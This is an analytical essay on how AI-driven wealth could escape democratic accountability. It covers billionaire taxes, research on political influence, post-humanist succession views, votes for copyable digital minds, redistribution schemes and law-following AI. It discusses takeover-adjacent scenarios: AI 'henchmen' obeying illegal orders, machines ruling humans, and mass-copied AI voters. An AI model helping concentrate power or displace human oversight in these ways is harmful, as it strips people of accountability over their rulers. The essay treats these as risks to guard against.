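Californians had to consider this risk when they voted on Proposition 40 in November 2026. It would have taken a one-time tax of 5% from residents with more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for healthcare. Supporters expected it to raise $100 billion. The governor, Gavin Newsom, opposed it because he thought rich people would leave and the state would lose their income tax. A Stanford study cited by CBS News found that billionaires who had already left, including Google's founders, had removed about 30% of the wealth the tax was meant to reach. The study found that the tax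 might raise only $30 billion. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose model of elites and revolts assumes that the rich can move their property out of reach, supported the tax anyway. Defenders of the tax pointed out that investors had put more money into California since the proposal appeared.

California voters rejected the billionaire tax by 52% to 48%, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. The legislature cannot undo the ban, though voters can.

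The opponents spent ten times as much as the supporters. Ynetnews' *The 'Avengers' won* reports that about 80 donors gave more than $333 million, including $102 million from Google co-founder Sergey Brin. A group of about two dozen, some represented by staff, held a conference call every Tuesday. Their advertisements featured emergency workers and local organisations because the organisers knew that the public would not sympathise with billionaires.

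The rich were better organised because each of them had far more at stake. Supporters estimated that the tax would cost about 200 people an average of $500 million each and bring the other 39 million Californians about $2,600 each. Someone worth $20 billion would have owed around $1 billion, so donating $40 million to oppose the tax made financial sense if it cut the chance of the tax passing by more than four percentage points. No individual voter had a financial reason to spend even a few hundred dollars supporting it.

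The result had causes besides money. The state's main teachers' union and its medical association also opposed the tax, and the worry about lost revenue was reasonable. Other taxes on the rich did better in the same election. Washington voters kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, Colorado voters adopted higher rates on high incomes, and California voters extended an existing tax on high incomes.

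But these are all taxes on income, so they show only that voters can tax a surgeon's salary or a banker's bonus. If a founder's shares rise by $10 billion and he does not sell them, he has no income from them to tax. Most of the new AI wealth is in this form, and voters have yet to show that they can tax it. Proposition 40 was the biggest attempt so far by an American state to do so.

### Whether the rich usually get their way

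Measuring the political influence of wealth requires evidence from more than one election. In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known attempt. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans about proposed changes in federal policy. For each change, they estimated how many people with middle incomes and how many at the 90th percentile supported it, and where the main interest groups stood. Then they checked whether the government made the change within four years.

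Gilens and Page found that the US government adopted a policy change about 18% of the time when only one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. The views of average citizens made almost no difference after controlling for those of affluent people and interest groups. Newspapers reported the study as showing that America was an oligarchy.

Omar Bashir objected in 2015 that the statistical method could not support this conclusion. Middle-income and affluent people mostly want the same things, so it is hard to tell whose wishes the government is following. Bashir applied the method to invented data in which average citizens did have influence, and the method often failed to detect that influence. The original model also explained only about 7% of the variation in what the government did.

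J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the majorities of affluent and middle-income people disagreed in only 185 of the 1,779 cases. The affluent got the outcome they wanted in 53% of these and the middle in 47%, or roughly 98 wins to 87. Peter Enns argued that the middle can do well even if politicians listen only to the rich. Suppose 70% of middle-income people and 60% of rich people support one plan, while 40% of middle-income people and 30% of rich people support another. A politician who cares only about the rich will still choose the plan that the middle prefers.

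Gilens and Page replied that getting what you want because somebody richer wants it too is not the same as having influence. They are right, and the distinction matters to anyone who thinks that authority depends on an equal say. Poorer people also get their way like this only as long as richer people agree with them. The two groups might agree less if AI made one rich by making the other's work worthless.

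Researchers who have since repeated the exercise in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden generally found that policy follows the preferences of people with high incomes more closely than those of people with low incomes. Campaigns in these countries rely much less on private donors than American ones do, so donations cannot be the whole explanation. Members of parliament tend to be well-educated professionals, who may simply share the opinions of people like themselves. A later comparison of many countries by Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell found that policy followed the preferences of the rich only slightly more closely.

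None of this research measures the power of billionaires. The affluent household in Gilens and Page's data had an income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Opinion surveys reach too few extremely rich people for anyone to run the same test on them. The critics have shown that comfortable professionals do not dominate American politics. Someone who can give $100 million to a campaign is in a very different position, and most of the evidence about such people comes from individual cases like Proposition 40.

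### Railways, oil and AI

The American magnates of the late nineteenth century used all four routes. In the early 1880s, Jay Gould controlled several railways, the Western Union telegraph network and a New York newspaper. When the US Treasury nearly ran out of gold in 1895, President Grover Cleveland had to turn to the banker J. P. Morgan, whose group supplied about $65 million worth on profitable terms. The Republican campaign of 1896, which relied heavily on banks and large companies, raised at least $3.5 million. The same share of today's economy would be about $7 billion, far more than any AI donor has spent.

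*AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (Krugman, 2026) argues that AI will do more damage now than it would have done in the 1950s, because American wealth is far more concentrated at the top. Relative to the economy, the largest fortunes of 1913 and today are closer in size than their dollar values suggest. John D. Rockefeller, who founded Standard Oil, had about $900 million in 1913, a little over 2% of the American economy's annual output. Elon Musk's $890 billion is nearly 3%.

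Voters eventually brought the magnates under some control. Congress banned corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907, the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, and a constitutional amendment allowed a federal income tax in 1913. After the Federal Reserve was founded that same year, a president no longer had to ask a banker for help in a panic. Californians gave themselves the power to propose and pass laws by popular vote in 1911, largely because the Southern Pacific Railroad had so much influence over their legislature. In 2026, both supporters of the billionaire tax and people who wanted to ban such taxes used that power.

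These precedents suggest that a democracy can recover from a period of extreme private wealth, though it took Americans several decades. Today's magnates are harder to regulate because a satellite network or an AI model can serve many countries at once, while each government controls only its own territory. But oil companies and banks also operated across borders, and governments learned to regulate them.

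The railways employed about a million Americans in 1900, and when their workers went on strike in 1877 and 1894, trains stopped across much of the country. Even owners who had bought influence over a legislature needed workers to run their trains. Anthropic is worth more than almost any company in history but has only thousands of employees. The rest of the economy still needs the labour of nearly everyone else. Strikes helped bring about the reforms that worked against Rockefeller, but if AI removed the need for that labour, such reforms would have to succeed without strikes.

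## The belief that humanity is a passing stage

Owners who no longer needed workers might still treat them well, but that would depend largely on what the owners believed. The Al Habtoor Research Centre thinks the most influential technology leaders already hold the dangerous belief that humanity is a passing stage. In its account, they therefore accept the suffering of living people for the sake of advancing intelligence. This belief shapes the systems they build. As governments come to rely on those systems for communications, surveillance and war, decisions pass to people whose aims voters have never endorsed.

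The post-human view is the belief that other forms of intelligence will succeed biological humanity, and that this would be good or at least acceptable. Someone who expects this to happen but dreads it does not hold the view.

The centre's evidence is mostly second-hand. None of its eleven references is an essay, speech or interview by Elon Musk, Peter Thiel or Sam Altman, the three men it discusses first. Two are articles by Émile Torres, one of their fiercest critics.

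### Thiel on freedom and survival

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, wrote in *The Education of a Libertarian* (Cato Unbound, 2009) that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible". He is sometimes said to doubt that democracy is compatible with technological progress, but by freedom he largely meant low taxes and limited government. He complained that welfare recipients and women, two groups he thought hard for libertarians to win over, had made "capitalist democracy" a contradiction in terms. He hoped that people who shared his views could escape politics through the internet, space travel and settlements at sea.

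The essay doesn't mention AI or suggest that humanity should give way to anything. Thiel even warned readers against believing that technology has a will of its own. After the passage about women caused an outcry, he added that no class of people should lose the vote, though he had little hope that voting would improve anything. He also objected that politics interferes with people's lives without their consent. He was using consent as an argument against an equal say, as Simmons might, but his remedy would help only the people able to leave. The essay is good evidence that a very rich man wanted to get away from democratic authority, but no evidence that he held the post-human view.

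In June 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it. Asked again whether the human race should survive, he said yes, and then talked about transforming human bodies and overcoming death. Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love* called the interview "deeply disturbing" but conceded that Thiel had said nothing overtly monstrous. WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist* offers a kinder explanation, that Thiel of course wants humanity to survive but fears that people terrified of catastrophe will give up their freedom to anyone who promises safety. The hesitation is odd, but his answer is better evidence of what he believes, and wanting to live for centuries is different from wanting something else to take one's place.

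### Musk's bootloader

A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. According to Arena's *The Silicon Man*, Musk wrote in 2014 that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and in 2025 that it increasingly looked as if they were. The comparison was at first a warning. In 2018 he called AI an existential threat and said that people would have to merge with machines to overcome it, as Axios' *Elon Musk* reported.

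Musk's later statements are more mixed. In July 2025 he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that he would want to be there to see it even if it wasn't (Hetzner, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, 2025). By October 2026 he was saying that serving as a bootloader could mean success for humanity, with humans spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still expressed concern about safety (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success*, 2026).

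Musk explained his position at greatest length in Dwarkesh Patel's *Elon Musk*, a podcast interview from February 2026. He expected human intelligence eventually to make up less than 1% of all intelligence, and he did not think people could stay in charge of machines so much smarter than themselves. He wanted intelligence to spread into the future, "ideally" including human intelligence. When Patel asked whether SpaceX's mission would still succeed if something happened to the humans and AI carried on from Mars, Musk said yes, and added that he was "very pro-human" and wanted people to be along for the ride.

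This comes fairly close to the post-human view, but it does not support the centre's claim that Musk ranks the survival of intelligence above the needs of people alive today. He thinks the two go together. He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would find people more interesting than rocks and would gain only a tiny number of extra robots by eliminating them. Patel objected that humans also want to understand the universe but have not expanded chimpanzees' territory. Musk replied that humans have set aside protected zones for them.

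A chimpanzee in a reserve may be safe and well fed, but it cannot dismiss the warden. Musk's other model of a good future was the Culture, a civilisation in Iain Banks's novels where very capable machines look after contented humans. Both models resemble the test case, with machines as the rulers. The strongest objection to Musk's hopes is therefore that people would survive in comfort but have no way to hold their rulers to account.

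Headlines about Musk are often more alarming than his words. IBTimes UK's *'No Way to Stop It'* says humans will "face extinction by 2036". In the interview it describes, Musk said people would almost certainly have lost control of AI by then, and he put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire* that in January 2026 Musk was presenting his companies as the means of saving humanity.

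### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a winner of the Turing Award, approves of the succession he predicts. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, he argued for it in four steps:

1. No government or shared opinion directs humanity as a whole.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They will go on to build intelligence greater than our own.
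4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concluded that AI, or humans augmented by it, will inevitably succeed us. He thinks people should take pride in this, much as they might in their children.

The fourth step is doubtful as a general rule, since brilliant physicists have often taken orders from less brilliant generals. It is more plausible when the gap in intelligence is as large as the one between humans and other animals. But even if all four steps are true, they don't establish a right to rule. A successful invader also gains resources and power without acquiring that right. Sutton's first step can also support a different political conclusion. Christiano begins from much the same fact, that people disagree about how to run the world, and concludes that each person should have an equal vote.

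Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary. This important concession to consent is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because nobody can refuse what will happen anyway. He also observed that most people have never had any influence over nuclear weapons or even their own governments. Faggella's *Richard Sutton*, an interview in a series about what would make a "worthy successor" to humanity, is subtitled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. Sutton is largely right that people have lacked control, but that doesn't give anyone else a right to rule them, just as it didn't for Hume's peasant.

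Sutton also doesn't want a few people to run everything. In his abstract for *The future of AI*, he opposes centralised control based on fear, and he recommended "decentralized cooperation" to an audience in Shanghai, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Sutton, the most open advocate of succession, is a professor with no great fortune rather than one of the billionaires the centre warns about.

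An argument between Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is better evidence for the centre's case. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled in a 2017 book that he had heard it at a party. Page defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and called Musk a "speciesist" for siding with humans. This is one man's memory of a conversation, but Page then had great power over the company that owned DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory.

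Arena suggests a grander version of this view, that building superintelligence could be the purpose of human life, even if no humans are left afterwards. The essay also describes a problem from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If people discovered that aliens had bred them for food, they would know what humans were for, but they would be unlikely to embrace that purpose. *The Silicon Man* answers that creating greater minds is a nobler purpose than being eaten. That may be true, but Nozick's example shows that people can learn their role in a larger process and still owe it nothing.

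### What the belief explains

The centre also has to show that this belief affects what companies do. Its main example is OpenAI, where researchers resigned because they thought the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harm, and where a memo declared a "code red" to defend ChatGPT's market position. Both incidents suggest that OpenAI was worried about its competitors, and a company that didn't see humanity as a passing stage might have behaved the same way. The centre's evidence about Palantir is that its chief executive, Alex Karp, praises organised violence and presents the company as a defender of Western civilisation, but someone could do both without expecting a successor to humanity.

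The centre also claims that this thinking has led governments to regulate imaginary future dangers and neglect present ones. That is unfair to the European Union, whose AI Act of 2024 deals largely with existing uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants.

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru made a more careful case in 2024. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, people in the first four hope to use technology to transform humanity or go beyond it. The rationalist community is devoted to better reasoning, effective altruists to doing the most good with their money and time, and longtermists to the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share members, donors and roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that they form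 a single bundle of ideas that motivates the race to build AGI.

The movements in the bundle do overlap. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose work inspired many longtermists, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Musk wrote in 2022 that a book by the longtermist William MacAskill was a close match for his own philosophy. But a person can adopt an idea without sharing all the beliefs of those who held it earlier, and the people in the bundle disagree about the most important practical question, which is what governments should do about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known rationalist, wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence. Thiel fears a world government more than he fears AI. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to explain to effective altruists why he is so hostile to them.

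Gebru and Torres can reply that both sides expect AI to decide humanity's fate and disagree only about the danger, while neither gives enough attention to the badly paid workers who label data for these systems. They are partly right, but a set of beliefs that leads some people to build a technology and others to demand a ban doesn't explain very well why anyone is building it.

### Longtermism and its limits

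Longtermism is the view that making the distant future go well is a key moral priority. Critics fear it because the future could contain so many people that the harm a data centre does to its neighbours would seem negligible by comparison. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom supposed that our local supercluster of galaxies has ten trillion stars and that each could support ten billion people, for a total of 10²³ people at any one time. He estimated that for every second of delay in settling those stars, about 100 trillion people who would otherwise have existed never will.

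Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should accept a delay of over ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The stars will last for billions of years, so a ten-million-year delay would lose less than 1% of the possible future, while extinction would lose all of it. This is a strong argument for developing AI slowly.

In a 2019 paper, Bostrom imagined a technology so cheap and destructive that any one of millions of people could use it to devastate civilisation. He considered constant surveillance of everybody as one possible defence, but he also discussed how it could lead to tyranny and did not recommend building such a system now. A ruler who thought that 10²³ lives were at stake might still impose one, even if eight billion people objected.

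In 2021, Hilary Greaves and MacAskill defended a strong form of longtermism, which claims that the best options in today's most important decisions are those with the best effects on the far future. Their argument that people ought to choose those options covers only cases where the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is modest and no serious moral constraint is in the way. They mainly have in mind someone deciding how to spend money on doing good. Unlike a ruler who seizes people's homes to pay for asteroid detection, a donor who funds it instead of mosquito nets violates nobody's rights.

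Most longtermists accept limits like these. Many also fear concentrated power for longtermist reasons, because a permanent tyranny could ruin the future almost as thoroughly as extinction. MacAskill, for example, works at Forethought, which published the warning about AI-enabled coups. But stating limits in a philosophy paper does not ensure that people follow them. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of the largest donors to longtermist causes, professed longtermism and still took billions of dollars of his customers' money. Nobody knows how far the philosophy influenced him.

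The leaders of AI companies generally say that they are working for human beings. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and Amodei presented his warning about democracy as a problem to solve. Altman wrote in 2017 that humans could either be the bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away or successfully merge with it, but he hoped for the merger. Such statements make it hard to believe that a shared contempt for humanity drives the industry, but the public has no means of enforcing these promises.

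### When kindness is optional

A king who despised his peasants still had to leave them enough grain to work and fight. As people lose leverage, a ruler's beliefs about them matter more, because he will look after them only if he chooses to.

In the imaginary country where AI had raised the mean income tenfold, the elite could support everyone else in modest comfort for 9% of national income. A ruler who cared about living people would consider that cheap, but one who held the post-human view might think the money would do more good running digital minds. Such a ruler might not keep people comfortable even if Musk's argument about robots is right, because that argument concerns only whether AI would gain much by eliminating humanity, and keeping people alive costs much less than keeping them comfortable.

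Moral beliefs already protect people with severe disabilities, who have very little leverage. The post-human view is an argument against extending that protection to everyone once machines have made everyone economically useless. That makes it dangerous even if few powerful people hold it, because a very small number of people might decide whether to extend the protection.

Depending on a ruler's good will is risky even when most rulers are good. Suppose nine out of ten possible rulers would look after people they did not need. If ten successive rulers were chosen independently, the chance that at least one would not is about 65%. The centre is therefore right to worry about what powerful people believe, but greed or indifference would do as much damage as the belief that humanity is a passing stage.

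### Widening the circle

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton cautioned against keeping AI agents in an inferior position. His warning raises the fair question of why political authority should answer only to humans if an AI system had interests of its own.

Species membership is a poor reason for political authority to answer to humans. The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the word "speciesism" in the 1970s for discounting a being's interests merely because it belongs to another species. Locke thought that "creatures of the same species and rank", born with the same faculties, should be equal, but he had no reason to ask whether the species or the faculties mattered. Kant's moral philosophy is about rational beings, whatever their bodies. Justifications of political authority centre on humans because humans are the only beings we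 know of who can consent to a law or help make one.

Nobody knows whether any existing AI system has interests. A chatbot's description of its feelings is weak evidence that it has any, because it learned from what people wrote about their own. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in 2024 that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or otherwise matter morally in the near future, and that companies should prepare for it.

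Having interests doesn't by itself entitle a being to vote. People have a duty not to torture a dog, but the dog has no part in making the law against it. An AI system that could understand a law and argue about it would have a stronger claim to a vote than the dog. Governments should also consider people who do not exist yet, as they do when they limit pollution. But future people cannot appoint, dismiss or contradict a representative, so anyone who claims to rule on their behalf is self-appointed.

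None of this gives AI systems a right to take humanity's place. British men kept the vote when women gained it in 1918, and a new kind of being with interests would likewise have a claim to consideration alongside humans. Justifying the replacement of humans would also require showing that people's claims lapse when something more intelligent comes along. Hardly anyone accepts that principle between humans; a professor, for example, has no more votes than her students.

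Sutton told Patel that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that kinship would be no reason to hand power to a future generation that turned out like them. The comparison with children also favours humans more than Sutton suggests. Children usually outlive their parents and inherit the house, but reaching adulthood doesn't entitle them to evict their parents.

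### A voter who can be copied

Even if some AI systems deserved a vote, giving each of them one would cause a problem that human voters do not. Carl Shulman and Bostrom discussed it in a 2021 paper on sharing the world with digital minds. Suppose there are 100 human voters and one AI voter, and somebody copies the AI 101 times. If all 102 AIs vote alike, they can outvote the humans in every future election, even though every human can still vote.

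If AI copies could vote, the people who control the copying would control election results. About 245 million Americans were eligible to vote in 2024. If it cost a dollar to make a copy and run it until polling day, someone could outvote them all for roughly $245 million. Parents also create voters, but their children can't vote until eighteen and often vote differently from them.

One remedy is to give an original and all its copies a single vote to share. This fits Condorcet's reasoning, since 102 voters who make the same mistakes judge no better than one. But if the copies are conscious and spend years doing different things, they will develop different interests, as identical twins do, so giving each 1/102 of a vote would be unfair. A legislature could instead limit how many such minds anyone may create, and do so before giving any of them a vote. That would protect both sides better,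 though governments would have to detect secret copies and prevent companies from making them abroad.

Christiano's principle of public equality rules out letting a company create enough AI voters to form a majority, because people could not then see that the system treated them as equals. Kolodny would object that the company stood above the human voters, and probably above the AI voters too, since it could create or delete the AIs.

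Consent has a similar weakness. A company could train a digital mind to agree to whatever its makers proposed. In one of Douglas Adams's novels, a restaurant serves an animal bred to want to be eaten. Most readers feel that the animal's enthusiasm does not settle whether it is right to eat it. Agreement is poor evidence of consent when the party asking for it also designed the wish to agree. A ruler therefore could not acquire authority over humans, or perhaps even over the AIs, by getting a billion minds he had built to agree to his rule.

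A government that served all needs equally might have to give nearly everything to machines. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some digital minds could get far more well-being than a human from the same resources. If a thousand dollars did a thousand times as much good for such a mind as for a person, a strict utilitarian would always give it the money. Raz's account does not imply this. It includes duties to other beings among the reasons that count, but few people think anyone has a duty to give up everything.

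The conflict might also be milder than it looks. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving humans 0.01% of resources and digital minds the rest. Musk told Patel that the economy could grow about a million times larger, in which case 0.01% of it would be a hundred times today's entire economy. Humans could therefore be extremely rich with a tiny share, as long as nobody could take it from them.

Someone would also have to decide to admit the new voters. When Parliament widened the British electorate in the nineteenth century, the existing voters had chosen the members who voted for the change. A company that built millions of minds and declared them citizens would be choosing its own electorate. In 2024, Utah's legislature barred the state from recognising AI as a legal person, and a later legislature could repeal that law if the evidence changed. Giving votes to minds that could outnumber everyone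 else would be much harder to reverse, because those minds would vote on the reversal.

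## Ways to keep power accountable

Only humans can vote now, so people still have time to protect themselves against rulers and companies that may stop needing them. Most of the proposals would give people money. A resident in the test case already has money, but she cannot punish or remove the people who decide how much she gets.

### Taxing AI to pay everyone

A basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to every member of a society. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that its effect on inequality depends on who pays for it. Suppose one person earns 10 and another earns 90. If the government gives each of them 20 from another source, their incomes are still 80 apart. If it taxes both at 25% and splits the proceeds equally, they end up with 20 and 80, and the gap falls to 60.

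The money could come from a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write and that companies count to bill their customers. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) suggests adding a percentage to each bill. At 10%, a company that charged $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The customer's own country would collect the tax, so Greece or Argentina could raise money from models that run on American computers, and a company could not avoid the tax by moving its data centre to a tax haven.

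Tax inspectors would have difficulty checking the bills. The company knows how many tokens its model used, but an inspector sees only the answer, and some models use many hidden tokens before answering. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that rent out the computers to keep independent counts. Where counting failed, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model. It would make companies open their models to auditors only as a last resort, though Irwin and colleagues concede that such audits are the only method that would work today. They have also not settled how to handle a firm that runs a free model on its own machines.

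The tax might also miss much of the work that AI takes over. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, because taxing what businesses buy from one another discourages investment. A bank that replaced its accountants with AI would presumably count as a business customer and pay no tax, even though displaced workers like those accountants are the reason for the tax.

Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to raise less over time. In their model, an economy needs physical machines and something to direct them, either people or AI. Once AI can do all the directing, software becomes plentiful and hardware becomes scarce, so the owners of chips and robots end up with nearly all the income. Suppose software's share of national income falls from 20% to 1%, while hardware's rises from 40% to 95%. Revenue from a 30% tax on software would fall from 6% of national income to 0.3%, while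 revenue from the same tax on hardware would rise from 12% to 28.5%.

This is probably too hard on the token tax. A bill for tokens includes the cost of the chips, so the tax falls partly on hardware, and a company with few competitors could keep its software expensive. But the advice to tax whatever is scarce is sensible, and Growiec and colleagues compare several ways of doing it:

| Measure | How it works | Main difficulty |
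|---|---|---|
| Capital tax, including chips and robots | Owners pay a share of the income from their machines | They can move the machines or the profits abroad |
| Permits | Companies bid for a limited number of permits to build chips or robots | Countries have to agree on the limit and police it |
| Land or energy tax | AI companies pay for the sites and electricity they use | Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today |
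| Consumption tax | Buyers pay a percentage of what they spend | It falls hardest on the poor, and misses whatever machines use for their own purposes |
| Universal basic capital | Everyone receives an equal share in companies' capital | Owners have to give up some of their shares |

A government could use any of these taxes to pay a basic income, but recipients would gain no power over those who paid the tax. Irwin and colleagues warn that states dependent on AI revenue may lose interest in their citizens, as some oil states have, and they want governments to pass the tax before that happens. But a government funded by the token tax would also depend on AI revenue. Customers could reduce that revenue by buying less AI, though people whose only income came from the government would have little spending to cut.

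Universal basic capital is more promising because it changes who owns the machines. Growiec and colleagues would not let people sell their shares, because the rich could then buy them up. But they describe the shares as rights to income, and shares without votes give their owners no say in what a company does. Even votes might not be enough. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta but has about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. A public fund that bought a fifth of the company could not outvote him.

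If the fund did have enough votes to control the companies, its managers would cast those votes. Norwegians can replace the parliament that oversees their oil fund, but in the test case the rulers would appoint the fund's managers. Public ownership would therefore give the rulers control of the companies too.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska is the best test of how secure a universal payment is. The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) describes the rules. In 1976, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar income from oil and minerals into a Permanent Fund. The state can spend the fund's earnings, but it cannot spend the principal without another amendment. Since 1982, the state has paid residents a yearly dividend. The statutory formula takes 21% of the fund's total net income over five years and divides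 half of that equally. If the fund earned $3 billion every year, 630,000 residents would each get $2,500.

In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, vetoed nearly half of the estimated $1.36 billion that the legislature had approved for Permanent Fund dividends. Oil prices had collapsed, and he faced a deficit of about $4 billion. Each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,052, as reported in the Anchorage Daily News' *Gov. Walker's veto cuts Alaska Permanent Fund dividends to $1,022* (2016). Many people had assumed that politicians would not dare to cut such a popular payment, according to the Center for Global Development's *The Latest Oil-to-Cash Battleground* (2016).

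Three-quarters of the legislators could have overruled Walker, but they did not hold a vote. Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former legislators sued him and lost. The court held that the constitution protected the money going into the fund but not the dividends paid from it. The legislature therefore had to approve the dividends every year, and the governor could veto them like any other spending.

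Walker suspended his re-election campaign in October 2018, saying that he could not win, and Mike Dunleavy became governor. The Bond Buyer's *Alaska's Permanent Fund a top issue in governor's race* reports that Dunleavy had called the dividend cut a breach of public trust and promised to restore the full dividend. In the Juneau Empire's *Gov. Walker reflects on rocky tenure, his legacy*, Wielechowski says the stands Walker took probably cost him the election. Wielechowski was not a neutral observer, since he had sued Walker. Voters were also angry about crime, and Walker's running mate had resigned that month. Still, Walker himself had predicted that the cut would be a defining issue of the election.

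Electing a new governor did not bring back the dividend formula. The state paid $3,284 in 2022, when oil was expensive, but only $1,000 in 2025. That was the smallest dividend ever after inflation, according to KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026). Dunleavy proposed about $3,600 for 2026, which would have used around half the state's savings. Some legislators preferred to spend the money on schools. They settled on a $1,000 dividend plus $200 towards energy bills, according to El Cronista's *Alaska sends $1,200 payments in October* (2026).

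The dividend gave Alaskans a reason to watch their governor closely, and they could act on what they saw by voting. Residents in the test case would have the same reason to be angry if their rulers halved the income, but the rulers would stay in office.

### Breaking up economic power

Because Carvalho doubts that elites would fund a basic income, he looks for ways to limit their power directly. He mainly proposes returning antitrust law to its original purpose. When Senator John Sherman introduced the first federal antitrust act in 1890, he compared a man who controlled the production of necessities to a king. Since the 1970s, American regulators have mostly asked whether a merger would raise prices or otherwise hurt consumers, and a merger can pass that test while giving one person great political power.

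In Carvalho's example of how ownership can hide control, someone owns 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company owns 51% of ten others worth $10 billion each, and each of the ten owns 51% of ten more worth $1 billion each. The owner controls all 111 companies, which are worth $300 billion together, but is entitled to only about 30% of their profits. If the companies are in different industries, the usual measures of market share might look normal. Carvalho wants regulators to map these chains of ownership and find the companies that many others cannot work without.

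Competition gives customers modest power over a company, because they can take their business elsewhere. It matters more for governments, because a state with several suppliers is harder to threaten. But the public has to rely on regulators and courts to keep markets competitive, and they are slow. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. A judge ruled for Meta in November 2025, partly because TikTok had become a serious competitor in the meantime. AI markets change much faster than courts decide such cases. Carvalho expects the industry to lobby hard against stricter rules, and he thinks citizens may need help from a rival group of rich people.

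He also urges democracies outside the United States to build their own AI systems, so that they could cope if an American supplier cut them off. This would not protect citizens whose own government used such a system against them.

Giving workers seats on company boards, which Carvalho does not propose, would give employees some control from inside the companies. In Germany, employees of companies with more than 2,000 workers elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers. The shareholders' side effectively chooses the chair, who can break ties. Worker directors get information early and can sometimes block a plan, but they answer to the company's employees. An AI company may have only a few thousand employees, most of them well paid, and the people whose jobs it eliminates work elsewhere. As the company automated its own work, even fewer employees would be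 left to elect these directors.

### Legislators chosen by lot

Carvalho would choose some legislators and minor officials at random from the whole population, as ancient Athens did and many countries still do for juries. He divides government into two problems, doing things efficiently and deciding whose interests come first. He expects AI to make the first easier and the influence of a rich elite to make the second much worse. If so, a legislature needs fewer experts and more people who share the public's interests. Random selection also involves no campaign, so nobody can decide who gets these seats by paying for one.

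Choosing a few legislators by lot would only slightly raise the share of elected members an industry needs to pass an unpopular bill. Suppose the AI industry wants a 100-member chamber to pass a bill that a third of the public supports. If voters elect every member, the industry needs 51% of them. If the state chooses 20 members by lot, about seven of those will probably support the bill, so the industry needs 44 of the 80 elected members, or 55%. A separate chamber chosen entirely by lot, with the power to veto laws, would be a much bigger obstacle.

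Legislators chosen by lot could hold the powerful to account, but voters could not vote them out because they would never stand for re-election, a drawback Carvalho acknowledges. A company could also offer them jobs for when their terms ended. Short terms and strict rules on later employment would help, and keeping the elected members alongside them would preserve the public's power to vote somebody out.

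### Software that refuses

These measures would be of little use against a ruler who ignored the legislature and had machines to enforce his orders. "Law-Following AI", a 2025 article by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, argues that developers should build AI agents to refuse orders to break the law, even from their owners. It calls an agent that would obey such an order an "AI henchman". Human officials sometimes refuse criminal orders, and a government that replaced them with AI henchmen would lose that restraint. O'Keefe and his co-authors think the law should place duties directly on AI agents, which it could do without giving them rights, and they are especially concerned about agents that exercise government power.

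Such an agent might not stop a ruler who changed the law first. The German parliament passed the Enabling Act in March 1933, with Hitler's stormtroopers in the building and the Communist deputies in prison or in hiding. The act let his cabinet make laws by itself. The agent would need a way to judge whether a law was valid. If it could judge this freely, it would have a great deal of power over elected governments. If it deferred to the courts, a ruler could try to control the courts.

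Some developers have written rules that go beyond existing law. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. It reasons that people who seize power this way have always needed the cooperation of "many hands", and it wants Claude to think of itself as one of them. Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts or elections can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. These are good questions, close to those that someone who believes in an equal say for everyone would ask, and they do not depend on what a ruler has declared legal.

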